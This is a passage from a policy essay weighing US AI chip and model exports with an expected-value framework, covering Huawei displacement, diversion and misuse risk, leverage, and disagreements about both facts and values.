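| Expected value of displacement | 60 | 10 |
| Other gains | 15 | 15 |
| Expected harm from diversion | −30 | −30 |
| Change in misuse harm | −5 | −5 |
| Total | +40 | −10 |

The chips, the buyer and the risks are the same in both columns, so the answer changes only because of what Huawei could do. The break-even point is 20%. An estimate of 60% may be reasonable if Huawei has made a firm bid with a delivery date, but 10% is closer if it has sent a salesman and has no chips to spare.

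Conditions on a sale change the result again. If inspections and customer checks costing $5 million cut the chance of diversion from 10% to 4%, *H* falls to $12 million. The totals become +$53 million and +$3 million, so the doubtful sale is now barely worth making.

However, the buyer might refuse those conditions. Where displacement is 60% likely, Washington is sure of $40 million if it does not insist on them, so it should insist only if the buyer is at least 75% likely to accept (40 ÷ 53). Where displacement is 10% likely, the sale is not worth making without the conditions, so Washington loses nothing by insisting. It can therefore be strictest where Huawei is not a serious competitor, which for now includes the largest Gulf projects.

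The value of displacing Huawei abroad is also easy to overstate. Because Huawei sells every chip it can make, an Ascend chip that does not go to Malaysia will probably go to a Chinese developer. An American sale would then keep Huawei out of a foreign government's ministry but leave China with more computing power at home. Officials who care most about influence abroad will still count this as a gain, but those who care most about China's AI development may not.

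### Why misuse has to be counted as a change

Suppose the chance of an attack costing $1 trillion is 20 in a million with the American sale and 15 in a million without it, because an attacker could use a Chinese model anyway. The full expected harm is $20 million, but the sale is responsible only for the difference:

(20 − 15) ÷ 1,000,000 × $1 trillion = $5 million

Attributing all $20 million to the sale would include attacks that would have happened without it. The sale could add no harm, or even reduce it if a well-guarded American model replaced a permissive Chinese one. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the Anthropic order of June 2026, which was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

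Alternatives reduce the harm from diversion much less than they reduce the harm from misuse, because each additional data center adds to China's computing power, while a second chatbot that gives the same advice adds little.

American chip controls could also delay attackers' access to capable AI models. If the controls slow Chinese developers, new open-weight models will arrive later. This is the best argument that chip controls can reduce the risk from individuals, who Amodei has said could make bioweapons, according to Semafor. The effect is indirect, and it is limited while American companies publish capable open models of their own.

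A more serious problem with the misuse term is that nobody can measure such small probabilities. Active Site's trial could not rule out even a doubling of novices' success rate, and no trial could tell 5 in a million from 50 in a million. If the sale raises the chance of attack by 50 in a million instead of 5, *M* becomes $50 million, and the net value of the sale that looked best falls from +$40 million to −$5 million. At 5 in a million, a loss of $10 trillion would have the same effect.

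A lack of past attacks does not rule out a serious one in the future. An opinion column, Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil said 13 years earlier that biotechnology had harmed approximately nobody, but that "when it's a problem, it's going to be a big problem". Small probabilities can also favor exports. If giving foreign laboratories a better model lowered the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by 20 in a million, that reduction alone would be worth $20 million.

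For this reason it makes sense to leave the largest harms out of the sum and set separate limits for them. Officials could refuse to let a model's weights go abroad once tests show that it could replace scarce weapons experts, however profitable the sale. They could then apply the rule to ordinary chip sales, where the misuse term is small. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) suggests a compatible principle, that the case for licensing grows as a sale transfers more lasting capability. Under that principle, a copy of the weights would need a licence, but ordinary use of a monitored service usually would not.

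### Does dependence give Washington leverage?

Countries that rely on American AI have reason to listen to Washington. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that computing infrastructure is "physical and sticky", so customers are unlikely to abandon it quickly. But cutting a customer off, or threatening to, gives every other customer a reason to prepare for losing access too.

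A ministry that would lose $50 million if it were cut off, and could keep a backup system for $2 million a year, should pay for the backup if it thinks the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 4%. Before June 2026, many ministries might have put the chance below that. Those that now put it higher will buy backups, which will make a threat to cut them off less effective even if they keep their American suppliers.

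Not every use of leverage has this effect. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments and later received American chips. An exchange like that, with terms the buyer knows in advance, can deepen the relationship. Licensing delays undermine this benefit. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing had cited the slow licences as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable.

Unpredictable rules also do damage. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that bargaining over export controls in trade deals puts their credibility at risk. Each shipment of H200s that Washington approves for China carries a 25% tariff. A Malaysian official who hears that the controls exist for national security could fairly ask why a payment makes the chips acceptable. According to a July 2026 Lawfare article, the inconsistency is structural. Governments tighten the rules for security,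 then loosen them because the companies America's lead depends on lose billions of dollars under strict controls.

Washington's bargaining power over chips may well be greater next year. The Decoder reports that, according to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's will halve in 2027. Some supporters of leverage say Washington should use it soon, before Chinese chips become plentiful, but the production forecasts do not support that urgency.

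American leverage over models seems to be shrinking, since customers who can switch models in an afternoon are hard to threaten with a loss of access. Another Lawfare article reports that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. The 61% figure is not directly comparable with the 15% that Nikkei reported, because it covers only the top models.

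### Chips cannot be recalled

Georgia Adamson, a researcher at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief that once chips have gone abroad "you really are not getting them back anytime soon", and that current allies may later become competitors. This would make it hard to change course if the risks turn out to be greater than they now appear. Amodei has argued that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. A data center approved for harmless uses in 2026 could be running far more dangerous models by the time the rules are updated.

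Chips lose value because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. But developers also find ways to get more from old hardware, so a chip's age is a poor guide to what someone could do with it.

Refusing a sale can also be hard to reverse. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that countries' ties to Chinese platforms deepen over time and make switching more expensive. For AI chips, though, a mistaken sale is harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. A customer that bought Huawei chips this year can buy Nvidia's later, at some cost, while the United States cannot retrieve Nvidia chips from a buyer who refuses to return them.

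Delivering the chips in stages avoids much of the problem. If the telecom company received 1,000 of its 5,000 chips first, and the rest only after an inspection, early diversion would do about $60 million of harm instead of $300 million. The buyer would still get all its chips if it kept its promises. G42's current terms discourage staged delivery because they reward buying quickly.

### Disagreements about facts

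Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Estimates of diversion have risen sharply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips, more than five times the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled in 2024, although the figures may cover different periods. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign clouds supply another two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If these figures are right, 10% is too low an estimate of the chance of diversion from a poorly supervised data center in Southeast Asia.

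People also disagree about whether chip controls work. The *Lawfare* article on open-weight models says that China closed much of the gap during three years of tightening restrictions, and suggests that the restrictions may have spurred it on. The *Hindustan Times* column says the evidence shows that the American lead is widening, and cites a Reuters report that the newest controls were already slowing Chinese developers. The estimates of diversion weaken the *Lawfare* argument. If Chinese developers had a million restricted chips and rented many more, their progress is weak evidence of what strictly enforced controls would have done.

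The same column defends the old policy of letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad as a deliberate trade-off, because it drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers. This is also an empirical claim, and the effect was probably small, since Huawei could sell its whole output anyway.

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to test in advance. The case for urgency in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) depends on there being limited time to set the terms of competition with China. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date moved. A slip of a year or two is a reason for less confidence in the next date, but it is little evidence that transformative AI is decades away.

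### Disagreements about values

Sacks and Amodei disagree about how much power the government should have, and more evidence would not settle that disagreement. Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026) reports that on a podcast in November 2026, Sacks accused supporters of tighter control of wanting "extreme centralization of power in the hands of the government". Amodei would let the government block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Even if they agreed on the chance of a catastrophe, they could disagree about whether avoiding it was worth giving officials that power.

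They could also disagree about how much guaranteed profit to give up to avoid a small chance of mass death. The rule hides this choice by converting deaths into dollars and treating a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a guaranteed loss of $1 million. Many people would pay much more than $1 million to avoid that risk.

Another question of values is whose interests to count. The rule as written counts only gains and losses to the United States. If a Kenyan clinic gets a better diagnostic tool, or a Gulf government uses American chips to surveil a dissident, the rule counts only the effect on American revenue or influence. Egan thinks it is unrealistic to require buyers to be democracies and would instead look at where their interests match America's. Someone who gives more weight to the dissident's safety could still oppose the sale even if they accepted every number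 in the table.

Relations with China raise a similar choice. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips, but he also says that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. Beijing's foreign ministry called his warnings about China "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether controls make an agreement less likely or give Beijing a reason to seek one. How much of its lead the United States should give up for an agreement depends on how much one fears a Chinese lead compared with an accident that neither country wants.
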